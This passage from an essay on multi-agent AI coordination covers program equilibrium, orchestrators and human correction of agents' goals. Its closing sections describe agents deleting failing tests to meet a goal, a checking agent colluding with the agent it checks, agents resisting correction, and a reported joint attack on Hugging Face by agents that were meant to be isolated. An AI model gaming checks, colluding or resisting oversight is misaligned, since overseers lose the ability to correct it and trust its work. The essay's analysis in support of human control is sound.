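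The principles made the agents safe but also stopped them from ever getting 10. This drawback was greater in a ten-round version of the game, where a lucky success could set a precedent for later rounds. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 96 out of a possible 100, and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83. With the principles, both kinds of pair scored exactly 50, because they took the safe 5 in every round and never formed a convention.

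A rule against arbitrary roles also causes trouble when the agents need such roles. In a game where a bridge collapses if two agents stay on it together, the principles raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first. A 2024 video shows two Waymo self-driving cars in a similar deadlock at a narrow passage, each trying to give way. Such caution works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but not with an equally cautious car.

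Like other-play, written principles need no director, but they work only if all the developers adopt them. Principles that suit one kind of problem can also be harmful in another.

### Programs that can read each other

Hobbes's first performer has no assurance because he cannot see whether the other party means to keep his word. A program can sometimes read the other party's program before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other. The simplest successful program has one rule:

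- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Suppose both fishers submit this program. The texts match, so both hold back and each gets 2. If B submits any other program, A's program overfishes and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to change his program as long as A keeps his. Neither fisher has to perform first or trust the other, and no sovereign punishes anyone. Tennenholtz adds that the computer running the programs does not need authority to carry out the players' actions. But the players must be sure that the program they read is the one that will run.

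Identical programs can also divide work if each is told which player it represents. In the two-job case, both agents could submit a program that gives job 1 to player 1 and job 2 to player 2. But a program that gives job 2 to player 1 and job 1 to player 2 would work just as well, so the agents or their designers still have to settle on one. Tennenholtz proves that suitable programs can support any feasible result that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to limit its payoff. Because so many results are possible, choosing a program is itself a coordination problem.

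Cooperation that requires identical text is also fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that two slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other, even if both players want to cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the same happens if one program is in C++ and the other in Python.

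A program can predict what another program will do by simulating it, and then copy its choice, but two programs that did this would simulate each other for ever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a program that avoids this by cooperating straight away with a small probability and simulating the other program the rest of the time. If that probability is 10%, a chain of simulations ends after ten runs on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and each earlier program copies that choice.

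Programs can also cooperate by using proofs about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with a program that defects. A simple version cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", then it can prove the claim itself. The system can prove such a statement for the claim that both programs cooperate, because if that claim is provable, both programs can find the proof and will cooperate. The claim is therefore provable, and both cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux,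 Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

Agents built on language models are much harder to read. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and no known method can use them to prove what an agent will do in a negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs with partial information about each other. A real agent might be able to question its partner, or might know only that both belong to the same model family. In their experiments with simple programs, more information led to more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The language models in Cat and Dog did not benefit in this way from learning that their partner was a copy, so this information helps only agents that can draw the right conclusion from it.

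#### Shared memory, copying and restoring

Software agents can also share a memory, as the DeLM agents did with their record of findings. People have noticeboards, but they also know many things they never write down. An engineer can even copy an agent that has already read a long set of documents, giving the team two agents with the same information, whereas Hayek's man on the spot cannot pass on his knowledge so completely.

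Engineers can also save an agent's state and restore it later. Suppose two agents each choose between two jobs at random. If an engineer restores both agents every time they choose the same job, they will take two attempts on average to choose different ones, and the failed attempts use only computing time. The agents need new random numbers for each attempt, or they will repeat the same choices. A restored agent forgets any promises it made after the saved point, and restoring it doesn't undo what it did outside the computer, such as sending an email or crashing a car.

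### What becomes of the sovereign

Hobbes's sovereign relies on his subjects' fear of death and loss. A software agent may own nothing, and it may stop running when its job ends, so there would be nobody left to fine later. Incentives can still affect some agents, since the o3 agents responded to a bonus that was only a number in a simulated company. But the same bonus did little for GPT-4.1-mini, whose teams finished 14 tasks with it and 12 without, because that model was bad at the work as well as at sharing.

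Developers can also penalise a model during training, which changes the model so that it becomes less likely to repeat the behaviour. A threat, by contrast, gives a person a reason not to act on his wishes but leaves the wishes unchanged.

A designer can often secure obedience without any threat by limiting what the workers can do. If the software lets a worker open only the files for its assigned task, the worker keeps to that task whatever goal it pursues. Unlike the power of Hampton's sovereign, these limits don't depend on anyone else's obedience, although they fail if an agent finds a way round them. The designer can also tell the workers to follow the orchestrator, but that is just another instruction they may fail to follow, as o3 failed to share information.

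#### A director with the same faults

An orchestrator often runs the same model as its workers. This doesn't matter if the team only needs it to choose between equally good arrangements, because that takes no better judgment than the workers have.

A copy is less useful for correcting a team's mistakes. Suppose a worker makes an error in 20% of tasks. If an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors, errors remain in 4% of tasks. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the worker, and half of the errors come from a misunderstanding they share, the copy misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so errors remain in 12% of tasks. The copy still catches many of the other errors, which may be why orchestrated teams had fewer coordination failures than teams of peers. But a shared misunderstanding can pass through every level of such a team, so the workers' agreement with their orchestrator is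 weak evidence that either is right.

#### Correcting a wrong common goal

Agents can also coordinate well on the wrong goal. Suppose a company wants a working program and tells a team of agents to make all the program's tests pass. If that is their only goal, the agents may agree to delete the tests that fail. An orchestrator with the same goal would not prevent this, so the company needs a person who can stop the team and change its goal.

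The authority to correct agents' goals differs from the authority that helps them coordinate. In the siege, commander B follows the coin toss because he thinks doing so gives the town its best chance. The agents that delete the tests have no such reason to obey the person who corrects them, because by their own ranking the correction makes the result worse. A group may therefore need somebody to choose among its plans and still not accept correction of its goal. A team that succeeds without an orchestrator may still need human control. People who want to keep that control have to build agents that accept correction, or rely on limits that work even if the agents resist it.

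Better coordination can make this control harder to keep. Developers sometimes use one agent to check another's work, and Duclaux and colleagues warn that the two may collude by coordinating on a result that suits their own preferences but defeats the purpose of the check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another jointly attacked the company Hugging Face, with one agent coordinating much of their work.

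Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control how much agents can find out about each other. For example, designers might not tell an agent which model's work it is checking. But agents that divide a job between them do better when they can see each other's progress, so designers may have to give teammates more information about each other than they give checkers about the agents they check.
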